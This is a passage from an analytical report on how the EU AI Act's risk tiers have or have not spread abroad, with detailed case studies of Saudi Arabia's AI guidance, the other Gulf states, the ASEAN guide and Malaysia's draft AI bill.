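Hopes that the AI Act will spread abroad rest largely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and the 1995 directive it replaced. Both spread widely. Greenleaf examined 33 data-protection laws from outside Europe for ten elements that appeared in the directive but not in earlier international agreements. He found at least seven of them in 19 of the laws. This is good evidence of borrowing, because the elements had no other international source. The EU rules also affected companies. By one count that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere.

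Even in data protection, the EU may get too much credit for spreading its rules. The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation based in Strasbourg, opened a data-protection treaty for signature in 1981, and some scholars speak of a "Strasbourg effect" instead. Companies also split their products by region when it suited them. When WhatsApp imposed new privacy terms in 2021, it applied some of the most criticised parts only outside Europe.

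The analogy between data protection and AI fails mainly because a foreign government gains less by copying the AI Act. Under EU data-protection law, the Commission can declare another country's protection "adequate", which lets companies send personal data there without further safeguards. Japan raised its standards and received such a decision. The AI Act has no equivalent. Even if Brazil copied every article of it, a Brazilian provider would still need to go through the EU's conformity assessment to sell a high-risk system in Spain.

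Companies also have less reason to copy the EU's rules. Data handling comes at the start of a product's development, so following two sets of rules means splitting the product early, and much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Crum adds that privacy law built on familiar concepts and mostly affected a few large platforms, while AI's risks are less certain and many suppliers make its applications.

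### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

Long before the AI Act, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* sorted explanations for the spread of policies, or diffusion, into four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of the field, treats diffusion as a consequence of interdependence, so similar policies that countries adopt independently in response to the same problem do not count as diffusion.

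Policies can spread through coercion, when powerful states or international lenders threaten sanctions or promise aid. They can also spread through competition, which *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* describes as governments trying to attract investment and sell exports by lowering the cost of doing business. Officials can also learn from the experience of others, or emulate a model because experts or respected countries endorse it. Emulation can bring legitimacy whether or not the model works.

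The table suggests what each would leave behind in a country that has no AI statute.

| Mechanism | Trace to look for | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coercion | A condition in a trade, aid or loan agreement, with a matching rule soon after | The rule came first, or no penalty was attached |
| Competition | Officials comparing their compliance costs with a neighbour's; special treatment for exporters | The rule burdens exporters and no rival has anything similar |
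| Learning | References to enforcement cases, costs or evaluations; changes where the original failed | The rule predates any results |
| Emulation | EU terms kept even where no local body can apply them; appeals to "international best practice" | Drafters can explain each departure from the original by local need |

If a ministry publishes a guideline with an EU-style high-risk list and refers to "conformity assessment", but the country has no body that could carry one out, that suggests emulation. Competition is more likely if the ministry published the same list after a year of talks with medical-device exporters, who wanted one set of documents for Europe and the home market.

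Learning is the easiest explanation to rule out for the high-risk tier, because its duties have not yet produced any results to learn from. A government may still have learned from the EU's legislative debate, though that is a much weaker form of learning. Learning is harder to rule out for the Article 5 bans, most of which have applied since February 2025.

Earlier research gives some reason to expect emulation anyway. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation across several economic policies, but concluded that textbook learning requires more information than governments have. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, a study of anti-smoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, found evidence of all four mechanisms, with imitation fading sooner than the others. Those cities share a national constitution, so they are an imperfect guide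 to how ministries in Riyadh or Hanoi behave. Still, if the pattern holds, borrowing driven by the Act's prestige should be concentrated in the years when the Act was in the news, and then decline.

Competition for AI companies probably discourages other countries from adopting the EU's rules. Most governments see AI as a source of growth, and the easiest way to attract an AI company is to regulate it lightly. The EU also has little power to coerce other governments, because the Act contains no adequacy decisions or similar rewards that the EU could withhold.

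### Few imitators, and a text that is hard to copy

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, found in 2025 that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the Act, although Peru already had two AI laws that resembled it. But Canada's bill had died in January 2025, when parliament was prorogued. Norway is adopting the Act itself. Bologa counted Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan among the countries taking a lighter approach.

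South Korea's AI law, passed in December 2024, uses EU terms such as "risk" and "transparency", but its rules differ considerably from the EU's. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, but outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, a tiny fraction of the AI Act's maximums.

This is strong evidence against a Brussels effect on the scale of the GDPR's. It is much weaker evidence about how far the tiers have spread, because Bologa looked mainly at laws and bills, and a count of those includes few guidelines, tender documents or company policies.

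Bologa reports one explanation for the shortage of laws, from Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin. The Act combines product-safety checks, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in one statute, with what Pagallo calls a "patchwork effect", and even EU lawyers struggle to interpret it. Bradford argues nearly the opposite about EU law in general, that its precise, detailed rules are easier for countries with less skilled agencies to emulate.

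They may both be right about different parts of the text. A small ministry can easily copy a list of banned uses or a four-level pyramid, but it can hardly reproduce the system of harmonised standards, assessment procedures and market surveillance in a few months. Complexity should therefore lead to partial copies that include the tiers but leave out that system. Crum likewise thinks other countries are most likely to adopt the bans.

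Crum's broader objection is that the Brussels effect treats relations between the EU and the rest of the world as competitive, when they could be more cooperative. He prefers "experimentalist governance", a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin in which jurisdictions face a shared problem without knowing what works. They watch one another's results and copy selectively, while keeping their autonomy. Crum points out that the Act itself leaves much open. National authorities mainly supervise high-risk systems, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and one approach may eventually crowd out the other.

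The Omnibus fits this picture quite well, since the EU rewrote parts of the Act before its central duties had applied to anyone. But experimentalism requires governments to monitor results, and the high-risk tier has not produced any. The theory is also hard to refute, since Crum says it may lead to convergence where policies prove effective and to lasting differences where circumstances differ. Testing it would require evidence of which results a government examined and what it changed in response.

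### When copying weakens protection

Almada and Radu worry about what happens if the Act does spread. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so its lawmakers based the Act mainly on their power to regulate the single market and wrote it as product-safety law. They argue that this form suits harms that engineers can measure, such as a machine injuring its operator. It is less suited to discrimination or damage to democratic debate, which can build up from many small acts and be hard to measure. Providers must also translate vague legal duties into software requirements, usually with no outside check before sale.

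Most countries do not share the EU's constitutional limits, so their parliaments could protect rights directly. But a parliament that uses the Act as a template may also copy its product-safety form. Companies and the public may then assume that a system that passes the checks respects people's rights. Almada and Radu use the term "Brussels side-effect" for the risk that the EU's success in exporting its rules weakens the values it wants them to carry. They thought this was more likely to happen through companies than through foreign laws, since legislators can add to the template.

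Brazil is an example of that reply. Its bill takes the Act's framework and tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights, according to *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025). The size of the side-effect also depends on what the country would have done otherwise. The template does harm if it replaces a strong rights law, but even a narrow safety check is probably a gain for a country that would otherwise have had no law.

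Almada and Radu focus on legislation, but the concern seems more serious for guidelines. In the EU, the tiers supplement the GDPR, equality law and courts that can strike down a measure for violating rights. A rejected job applicant in Madrid can use all of these whatever tier the hiring tool is in. If a ministry abroad copies only the tiers, it may label a system "minimal risk" even though people have no way to complain about it.

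### Pressure from Brussels, Washington and Beijing

The EU lobbied other governments to adopt its AI rules rather than leaving their spread to the market. In 2023 the EU and its member states sent officials to discuss AI rules with at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines, according to *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, said the aim was to have EU regulation "copied, applicable and mirrored", as with the GDPR. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty rules would stifle innovation, and a South Korean official was more interested in the G7's work.

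In October, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a confidential draft of ASEAN's AI guide that had no category of unacceptable risk. ASEAN had sent the draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and an IBM executive welcomed its similarity to the NIST framework. Senior officials in three member countries thought the EU had moved too fast.

The guide's drafters more likely left out a banned tier deliberately than overlooked it. They were working in the same year that EU envoys were promoting one, and their October draft already lacked it, although an earlier draft could still show otherwise. In *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation*, Wang (2024) also treats the guide as a departure from the EU's approach. By then the Commission had scaled back its aims, telling Reuters that it wanted similar principles and was "not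 seeking full harmonisation".

The envoys had no means of threatening anyone, so none of this was coercion. The influence of training for foreign regulators, which Almada lists among the EU's gentler tools, would be easier to trace because training produces named programmes and course materials that outsiders can compare with the rules that follow.

The United States, by contrast, has resisted EU regulation, and Almada notes that by March 2025 President Trump had acted against rules his administration considered unfair. That February, the US and Britain had refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which China and every EU member state supported. Crum reports that American complaints, and similar ones from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The EU postponed the high-risk rules the following year, but lawmakers gave other reasons, so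 it is uncertain how much American pressure contributed.

A smaller country may feel such pressure through trade talks, where the terms that matter are narrow. A government that promised not to demand source code or technical files from foreign software companies could still publish a guideline with four risk tiers, but it would have given up the means of checking whether those companies had put their systems in the right tier. Comparing only the guideline with the AI Act would not reveal this loss.

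China has developed its own domestic rules, with separate ones for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated content. Bradford says it has exported its standards by building infrastructure abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that governments sharing the Chinese Communist Party's regulatory aims might copy China's laws, and that Chinese exports might spread its standards. Crum says the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, appears to have reduced Beijing's interest in regulatory cooperation.

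Chinese influence can coexist with EU vocabulary. A city could adopt a guideline that classes facial recognition as high-risk and then buy a Chinese camera network whose default settings determine how long it stores faces and who can search them. Evidence of this influence would be in the purchase contract and the technical manual.

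## Tiers in official guidance: the Gulf states

Saudi Arabia has had four AI risk tiers since September 2023. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the state body in charge of data and AI, put them in its AI Ethics Principles, which set no penalty for ignoring them. According to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the country has no AI-specific law and has announced no formal process to pass one. The closest thing was a draft "AI Hub Law" of April 2025, which would have let foreign entities store data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws but did not regulate AI.

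### Four tiers and what each asks for

SDAIA addressed the Principles to everyone who designs, uses or is affected by AI in Saudi Arabia, in both the public and private sectors. Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker (2024) describe the four tiers in *Artificial Intelligence Law*. The table shows them beside the EU's.

| Saudi tier | Examples in the Principles | What the Principles ask for | What the matching EU tier entails |
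| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little or no risk | Spam filter | No restrictions, though ethical compliance is recommended | Staff literacy only |
| Limited risk | Technical programs relating to function, development and performance | Compliance with the Principles | Disclosure, marking and labelling |
| High risk | None | "Pre- and post-conformity assessments", plus the Principles and any relevant statutes | Design requirements, conformity assessment, registration, monitoring |
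| Unacceptable risk | Social profiling, exploiting children, distorting behaviour | Not allowed | Ban |

Saudi Arabia's guidance uses the EU's "limited risk" label but attaches different requirements to it. In the EU, the tier mostly requires telling people that they are dealing with AI. In Saudi Arabia, a limited-risk system is subject to all seven of the guidance's principles, which range from fairness and privacy to accountability, and each principle comes with controls for four stages of a system's life. The Saudi tier is more demanding on paper, but its only example could describe almost any software, so a company would have trouble working out whether the tier applies to its system.

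The high-risk tier, by contrast, borrows the EU's technical term "conformity assessment" without saying what a system has to conform to or who assesses it. The phrase "pre- and post-conformity assessments" is also unclear, though it probably means one check before release and another afterwards. The Principles mention ethics, privacy and risk assessments elsewhere, and a company could reasonably treat those as the required assessments.

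Suppose the Singapore firm from the EU example sells its CV-ranking tool to a retailer in Riyadh. In Spain, the tool would be high-risk because Annex III lists it. The retailer in Riyadh has to decide for itself whether ranking job applicants poses a high risk to "basic rights", the only description the Principles offer. If it decides that the tool is limited-risk, it skips the conformity assessments, and outsiders have no list they can use to prove the decision wrong.

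The two systems also treat profiling differently. In the EU, a provider whose system profiles people cannot use the exemption from the high-risk tier. The Saudi Principles prohibit AI systems that profile individuals or communities, unless the company's own compliance officer approves an exception or a sector regulator's code of ethics allows one. It is unclear how this fits with the outright ban on "social profiling" in the top tier.

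### A copy of the pyramid, probably not of the law

SDAIA published the final Principles almost a year before the AI Act entered into force, so any EU text it drew on for the tiers must have been a draft. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) reports that the first version was released at a summit in Riyadh in September 2022. Lexis' *Saudi Arabia* (2023) reports that the section on risk categories was new in the final version. SDAIA therefore added the tiers between September 2022 and September 2023, 17 to 29 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

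The wording also suggests that the Saudi text drew on the Commission's material. "Limited risk" is a term from the Commission's pyramid, not from the Act. The Commission's 2021 announcement gave spam filters as an example of minimal risk and said it would ban systems that threatened people's "safety, livelihoods and rights". The Saudi text gives spam filters as its example of little or no risk and defines unacceptable risk as a risk to people's safety, livelihood or rights. Two drafters might independently choose safety and rights, but probably not livelihood as well.

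All of these details come from the Commission's public summary. The Saudi text lacks what is found only in the legal text, above all the list in Annex III. SDAIA very probably copied the pyramid as the Commission presented it to the public, directly or through an intermediary such as a consultant's slide. That would also explain why the Saudi text uses the term "conformity assessment" without the procedures that give it meaning.

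SDAIA gives a different account of the document's origins. In Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026), an Arabic newspaper report, SDAIA's spokesman said work began in 2021. He did not mention the EU but did name UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, which adopted its own recommendation on AI ethics that year. SDAIA's executive guide to AI ethics, *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024), builds on the OECD's five principles and also cites UNESCO.

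The two accounts are compatible. UNESCO's recommendation opposes the use of AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and the Saudi Principles prohibit both in their chapter on reliability. But UNESCO's text has no four-level pyramid. SDAIA seems to have based most of the document on international ethics texts, then added the EU's tiers in the last year of drafting.

The final version also dropped a waiver in the consultation draft. GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* takes this as a sign that SDAIA wanted ethics to underpin every AI project. SDAIA tightened the text but added no penalty.

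### Badges, registration and audits

The organisation that runs an AI system does most of the checking. Under the Principles, it should fill four roles: a head of AI ethics (the chief executive or chief data officer), a compliance officer, a "responsible AI officer" and an assessor who audits its AI systems. An annex provides self-assessment tools, including an ethical impact assessment, a fairness assessment and a checklist for each stage of a system's life. One checklist item is whether the team designed an appropriate level of human oversight, and a team that answers yes does not have to send the answer to anyone.

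Organisations may register with SDAIA voluntarily. SDAIA can then measure their compliance, recommend improvements and award "motivational badges" that reflect their progress. This probably helps companies that already care about AI ethics. It is less likely to reach a company that has put a dangerous system in the lowest tier, because that company has no reason to register. The EU's registration duty for exempted systems is meant to deal with that problem.

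The Principles give SDAIA an audit role on paper. It is to monitor compliance, either through sector regulators or through a "defined compliance mechanism" that the Principles do not explain, and to audit ethics activities when required. This role is backed by a cabinet decision, Resolution 292, which gives SDAIA the task of writing AI policies and monitoring compliance with them, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. But in January 2024 Meenagh and colleagues knew of no enforcement powers attached to the Principles and no AI-specific enforcement in the country. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* describes the consequences of a review as support and recommendations.

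The top and bottom tiers of the Principles closely follow the Commission's, but the document scores low on the five features of the EU model. It has a ban in name only, has no high-risk list, only requests checks before release, gives its auditor unclear powers and sets no penalty.

The Riyadh retailer's binding duties come from the Personal Data Protection Law, which has applied in full since September 2024. It requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, which includes decisions based on automated processing of personal data. Fines can reach 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million), or double that for repeat offences, and a rejected applicant can claim compensation for material or moral damage. The law applies whichever AI tier the retailer chooses, so the choice has little legal effect. It may still matter in practice, because a ministry or state-owned company may not feel free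 to ignore guidance from a state authority, and public buyers can write such guidance into contracts.

### A score from 1 to 16

In 2026 SDAIA published a second instrument, the National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework, though sources differ on the date. Gowling WLG's legal guide *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates publication to April. Arab News' *Kingdom launches framework for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reported the launch on 14 July, and Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* dates its adoption to the same day. SDAIA most likely released the text in April and formally launched it in July. The International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*, an undated US government notice, calls the framework a draft that separates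 low-risk from high-risk applications. It may be describing an earlier version.

The sources describe the same process but count its phases differently. Gowling WLG lists five: define the system's context and scope, identify the risks, assess them, treat them, and monitor the results. Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* lists four because it combines identification and assessment.

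In the assessment phase, the organisation rates each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for impact, then multiplies the two. Gowling WLG gives the bands, which produce this matrix:

| Likelihood per year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-certain, 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |
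| Likely, 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Unlikely, 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Rare, under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |

Suppose the Riyadh retailer receives 5,000 applications a year and its CV tool wrongly marks down one in 1,000, the same figures as in the earlier scoring example. The chance of at least one error in a year is above 99%, so the likelihood is 4. If the retailer rates a missed interview as a medium impact (2), the score is 8, which is high. If a recruiter rereads the low-ranked CVs and catches nine in ten errors, the chance that at least one goes uncaught in a year falls to about 39%. The likelihood then drops to 3 and the score to 6, which is medium.

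The annual bands remove some of the ambiguity that divided Ana and Ben, the two assessors in that example. Ana's figure was the chance of an error per applicant, not per year. But the retailer still chooses which event to score. If it scores "a pattern of discrimination against women" instead of "a wrongly rejected applicant", with a 5% chance per year and a high impact, it gets 2 × 3 = 6, a medium risk, even without the recruiter's second look.

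The score also depends on the size of the employer. A shop that receives 100 applications a year and uses the same tool without rereading has just under a 10% chance of at least one error, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Its applicants face the same odds as the large retailer's, but its risk is rated medium and the large retailer's is rated high. An EU tier does not change with the number of applicants.

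Only one of the matrix's sixteen combinations is rated a catastrophic risk. SDAIA reserves catastrophic impact for the worst outcomes, such as threats to public safety or the loss of basic rights, yet a system with a 40% chance of causing one within a year scores 12, which is only high. If the chance is below 1%, the same harm scores 4, in the same band as a near-certain minor nuisance. The framework defines risk to include uncertainty about how a model will behave, but the score does not include that uncertainty.

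An organisation whose system scores high chooses how to respond, with no fixed duty triggered by the score. It can avoid the risk by changing or stopping the system, reduce it, shift part of it to others through contracts or insurance, or accept it if it lies within agreed limits. It then assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to approve, restrict or stop the system. This is closer to the voluntary US approach, in which each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, than to an EU tier.

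The framework's appendix works through a deliberately low-stakes example. A government agency uses a language model to help staff draft internal reports, a person reviews every output, and the model handles only non-sensitive information. The assessors identify eight risks and rate all of them medium, partly because seven of the risk matrix's sixteen cells are medium. If a well-supervised drafting aid is rated medium on every risk, the rating will do little to help a regulator find the systems that need attention. The register of risks and safeguards behind the rating is probably more useful.

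### Do the scores replace the tiers?

Gowling WLG describes each phase of the framework but does not mention the four tiers or say that SDAIA has withdrawn them. The framework draws on the seven AI Ethics Principles, so the 2023 document is evidently still in use. The tiers and scores most likely now coexist.

Tiers and scores can coexist because a tier describes a whole system, whereas a score describes one of the system's risks. A ban on social profiling could apply before scoring begins, as Article 5 does in the EU, and the scores could then help a company manage the remaining risks. But someone would have to specify that order. The first phase of the 2026 framework, in which the organisation itself lists the system's allowed and forbidden uses, looks like the natural place to refer to the 2023 ban.

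Until SDAIA explains the connection, "high" has two meanings in Saudi guidance. A CV tool could be high-risk under the Principles because of its effect on applicants' rights, even if every risk in its register scores medium. A tool with a high-scoring risk in its register could also fall below high-risk under the Principles. In either case, a company asked whether its tool is "high-risk" could truthfully answer yes or no.

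The 2026 framework draws on different sources from the tiers. Its seven categories of risk, from discrimination to system safety, match the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository, a database that MIT researchers published in 2024, in the same order. Like the MIT database, it also classifies each risk by whether a person or the system caused it, whether it was intentional and whether it arose before or after launch. Its list of reasons why AI risk is hard to measure, such as dependence on outside suppliers and the gap between tests and real use, follows the list in NIST's framework. The scoring also had a Saudi precedent in the National Cybersecurity Authority's *National Framework for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, which contains a matrix of likelihood and impact.

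SDAIA took its tiers from the EU in 2023 and most of its working method from American sources in 2026. It grounded the result in Islamic values such as justice and human dignity. Someone who looked only for the EU's labels would conclude that Saudi Arabia had followed the EU, and would miss the risk management framework that SDAIA is now promoting. According to Riyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), SDAIA presented the framework to more than 150 specialists from 45 organisations at a forum in Riyadh.

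The new framework also appears to be non-binding, since its stated purpose is "to guide" organisations. The law firm Gowling WLG expects the framework's accountability principles to influence future enforcement and liability decisions. This forecast is plausible, because a court or regulator that needs a benchmark for reasonable care might well use the national framework. Other Saudi regulators are issuing guidance in the same style. CST's *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026), the telecoms regulator's guide for technology companies adopting AI, states that it is advisory and not binding.

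### Qatar, the UAE, Oman, Kuwait and Bahrain

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) consists of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). As of January 2025, none of the six had a comprehensive AI law, according to Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) in *AI Governance in the GCC States*. The binding rules that exist mostly come from financial regulators or data-protection law.

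Qatar's central bank has issued AI guidelines that, despite their name, bind the financial firms it licenses. A bank that ignores them defies its supervisor, whereas a Saudi retailer that ignores SDAIA's tiers takes no comparable risk. The guidelines apply only to the financial sector, so they don't cover an employer in another industry that screens CVs with AI. Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency has also published guidelines on adopting AI securely.

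The UAE government's AI ethics guidelines tie their principles to the UN's development goals and describe a planned "AI Seal", a mark for companies whose AI is ethical and of high quality. Like the Saudi badges, the seal rewards good conduct but carries no penalty for bad conduct. The country's central bank has added guidance for the financial sector.

The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data-protection rules, has gone further than the federal government. In September 2023 it added a regulation on processing personal data with autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which Albous and colleagues call the first enacted regulation of its kind in the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Reports in June 2026 of a federal AI authority suggest that enforcement could eventually become national, but an authority can only enforce duties created by a law or decree.

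Oman and Kuwait have less law and policy to support risk tiers. Oman has had a data-protection law since 2022, but Albous and colleagues find that its AI strategy lacks clear implementation plans and measurable goals. Kuwait's 2024 data regulation covers only telecoms and IT service providers and excludes the government's own data, so a ministry could use AI to score welfare applicants without being subject to it. *From Vision to Validation* (2025), which builds an index of AI adoption in the Gulf, considers only the Saudi and UAE data-protection laws close to the GDPR in scope. Data law matters for the tiers because it gives a person harmed by a badly classified system somewhere to complain.

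Bahrain has taken the opposite route from Saudi Arabia with a 2024 bill that would be binding but has no risk tiers. The upper house of its parliament passed the bill, which relies on licences and prison terms. Some sources wrongly describe it as enacted. If it became law, the authorities could punish someone for an AI offence without first deciding how risky the system was. The bill owes little to the EU's design, and the Gulf document closest to that design is not binding.

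The GCC states' joint commitments are also non-binding. All six support UNESCO's recommendation and the UN General Assembly's 2024 principles on AI, and none has joined the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty. Albous and colleagues mark all six as outside the OECD principles. This is somewhat misleading for Saudi Arabia, because the G20, of which it is a member, endorsed those principles, and SDAIA's guide builds on them.

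### Six strategies and the worry about ethics-washing

Albous and colleagues analysed the national AI strategies of all six Gulf states, published between 2018 and 2024. Two of the researchers coded each document against a predefined list of themes, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.78). All six strategies mentioned privacy, five mentioned accountability, five mentioned transparency, and four mentioned fairness. Only three (Bahrain, Oman and the UAE) mentioned human oversight.

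Albous and colleagues describe the region's approach as "soft regulation", in which governments prefer strategies and ethical principles to binding rules. The number of AI governance documents issued jumped to four in 2024, while Gulf laws gained only one AI-related provision. They argue that flexible guidance lets governments and companies adopt AI quickly, but they worry that nobody may be able to enforce the ethical standards. This could lead to "ethics-washing", meaning grand ethical declarations without robust enforcement.

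The study is good evidence that binding rules are lacking, but much weaker evidence of ethics-washing. It examined government documents, which the researchers acknowledge can miss informal practice. For example, a Gulf regulator might settle a problem with a phone call that never appears in a strategy. The concern about ethics-washing comes from earlier scholarship and from the gap between principles and laws, rather than from cases in which a company broke the principles without penalty.

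Coding the strategies also misses some of the guidance. The study leaves Saudi Arabia off its list of countries that mention human oversight, although the Saudi AI Ethics Principles ask for human oversight of high-impact decisions. It also says in one place that all six states have comprehensive strategies and in another that Bahrain lacks one. These problems do not change the finding on enforcement, but they make the comparison of principles less reliable than the counts make it appear.

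SDAIA could answer much of the worry by publishing how many organisations have registered, how many audits it has carried out, and whether it has ever told a company to move a system into a higher tier. One published case of SDAIA rejecting a company's "limited risk" label would be better evidence that the tiers work than another set of principles.

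## Tiers in draft rules: Southeast Asia and India

Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are drafting rules that could give AI risk tiers more legal weight than they have in Saudi Arabia. All three drafts contain a forbidden tier and a high-risk tier, and none had become law by autumn 2026. They differ most in who assigns a system to a tier and by what test. Malaysia's proposed ban depends on the intent of the people who build or use the system. In Thailand the cabinet would make most decisions, and in Indonesia companies would apply broad criteria to their own systems. India and Singapore have considered the same problem and chosen not to write tiers into law, at least for now.

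### The ASEAN guide leaves the rating to each company

ASEAN published a voluntary guide for the region in February 2024. It has three risk levels but no banned tier or high-risk list. Companies rate their own systems, and the rating mainly determines how closely people should supervise them. With a human "in the loop", the system makes a recommendation and a person decides. With a human "over the loop", the system acts while someone monitors it and can step in, and with humans "out of the loop", it acts alone.

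The guide lists CV screening among the uses that can perpetuate discrimination if companies manage them badly, but gives it no risk rating. Two retailers in Manila could therefore buy the same CV-ranking tool and rate it differently. One could rate it high-risk and have a recruiter make every decision, while the other could rate it low-risk and let the tool reject applicants without human review. The guide gives no outsider authority to correct either rating.

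The guide also contains better evidence of EU influence than its three levels. It states that its drafters referred to the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a voluntary text of April 2019, and to UNESCO's recommendation. One of the guide's seven principles, "Privacy and Data Governance", has the same name as one of the seven requirements in the EU text. But this documented influence concerns ethical principles. The 2019 text has no risk pyramid, because the Commission first proposed one in 2021.

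ASEAN encourages national authorities to consult the guide when they write their own policies. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia have since departed from it by proposing to ban some uses of AI.

### Malaysia: a ban that depends on intent

Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024. They encourage developers and deployers to adopt principles such as fairness and transparency alongside existing law. On 10 July 2026 the country's National AI Office went further and published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill, with three weeks for comments. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the bill would become Malaysia's first comprehensive AI law. The paper proposes three tiers:

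- Unacceptable risk: someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm. The bill would prohibit it outright.
- High risk: nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. Developers and deployers would have to assess risks, keep documentation, provide human oversight and monitor the system.
- Low risk: the system presents no foreseeable material harm. Its developers and deployers would only need to give "due regard" to five general principles, among them human dignity and accountability.

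The labels resemble the Commission's, but the test for the top tier has little in common with Article 5 of the AI Act. Article 5 bans practices, often regardless of good intentions. Its ban on manipulation, for example, covers systems that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour as well as those built for that purpose. Under the Malaysian test, a ministry could score citizens on their behaviour and ration services accordingly without entering the top tier, as long as it meant to make the service fairer. Live face recognition in a shopping street could also stay out of the top tier if it were well intended.

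One advantage of an intent test over a list is that it does not go out of date. The EU had to amend its law to ban apps that make intimate images of real people without their consent. Malaysia's test would probably have covered a purpose-built app of this kind from the start.

The drawback is that intent is hard to prove. An outsider can compare a system with a list of banned practices by looking at what it does. To show intent, an authority would need internal emails, design documents or testimony, and it would usually start looking for them after someone had been hurt. The top tier would then work more like criminal law than like the EU's product rules. The tier would also depend on the person rather than the product, so a voice-cloning tool could be high-risk when its developer sells it and prohibited when a fraudster uses it.

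The paper names four kinds of harm as a baseline: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, and contravention of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe this list as non-exhaustive.

The CV-ranking tool might discriminate without causing any of the four harms on the list. Suppose a retailer in Kuala Lumpur uses the tool, and it marks down women with career breaks. Nobody is killed or injured. The constitution includes equality among its fundamental liberties, but in 2005 Malaysia's Federal Court held, in a case about a flight attendant who lost her job over a pregnancy, that constitutional rights protect people against the state, not private employers. The Employment Act's anti-discrimination provision covers disputes between employers and existing employees, not applicants. If the same tool mishandled applicants' personal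 data, however, it would break a written law and could count as high-risk for that reason.

The definition is therefore narrow for discrimination, but the phrase "any written law" makes it very wide elsewhere. Taken literally, it would make software designed to dodge a minor licensing rule an "unacceptable" system. The drafters presumably do not mean this, and adding a threshold of seriousness to the bill would fix it.

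The line between high and low risk is also unsettled. According to Baker McKenzie, the office wants risk evaluated rather than fixed as a static label, based on the harm's likelihood, severity, scale and duration, and whether it can be undone. This is closer to a risk score than to Annex III. But the office also proposes a Central AI Authority that could impose mandatory or voluntary requirements by class of system, sector or setting, and sector regulators could write codes of practice under it. If the Authority used these powers to name particular uses, Malaysia would have a high-risk list, written by officials after the law had passed.

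The Authority would maintain the risk framework and supervise assessments, which suggests that developers and deployers would make the first classification themselves. Unlike SDAIA, it could investigate. Developers and deployers would have to report every AI incident, including near misses, and members of the public could also complain. The EU's reporting duty covers only serious incidents with high-risk systems. A broader duty could help the Authority find systems in the wrong tier, but it might also overwhelm a new office with trivial reports.

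Rahmat Lim & Partners expected the bill to reach parliament in 2026. By 5 October, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was indicating early 2027 instead, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). He said high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight. Any part of the July proposal, including the intent test, could still change before the bill reaches parliament.

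### Thailand: two bans in the act, the rest by decree

Thailand has changed its plans for who decides the tiers more than any of its neighbours. A draft decree of 2022 closely followed the EU's 2021 proposal and included its own lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. In May 2025 the Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA), which leads on digital regulation, consulted on draft principles for a law that would have left regulators for each sector to draw up these lists instead of including them.

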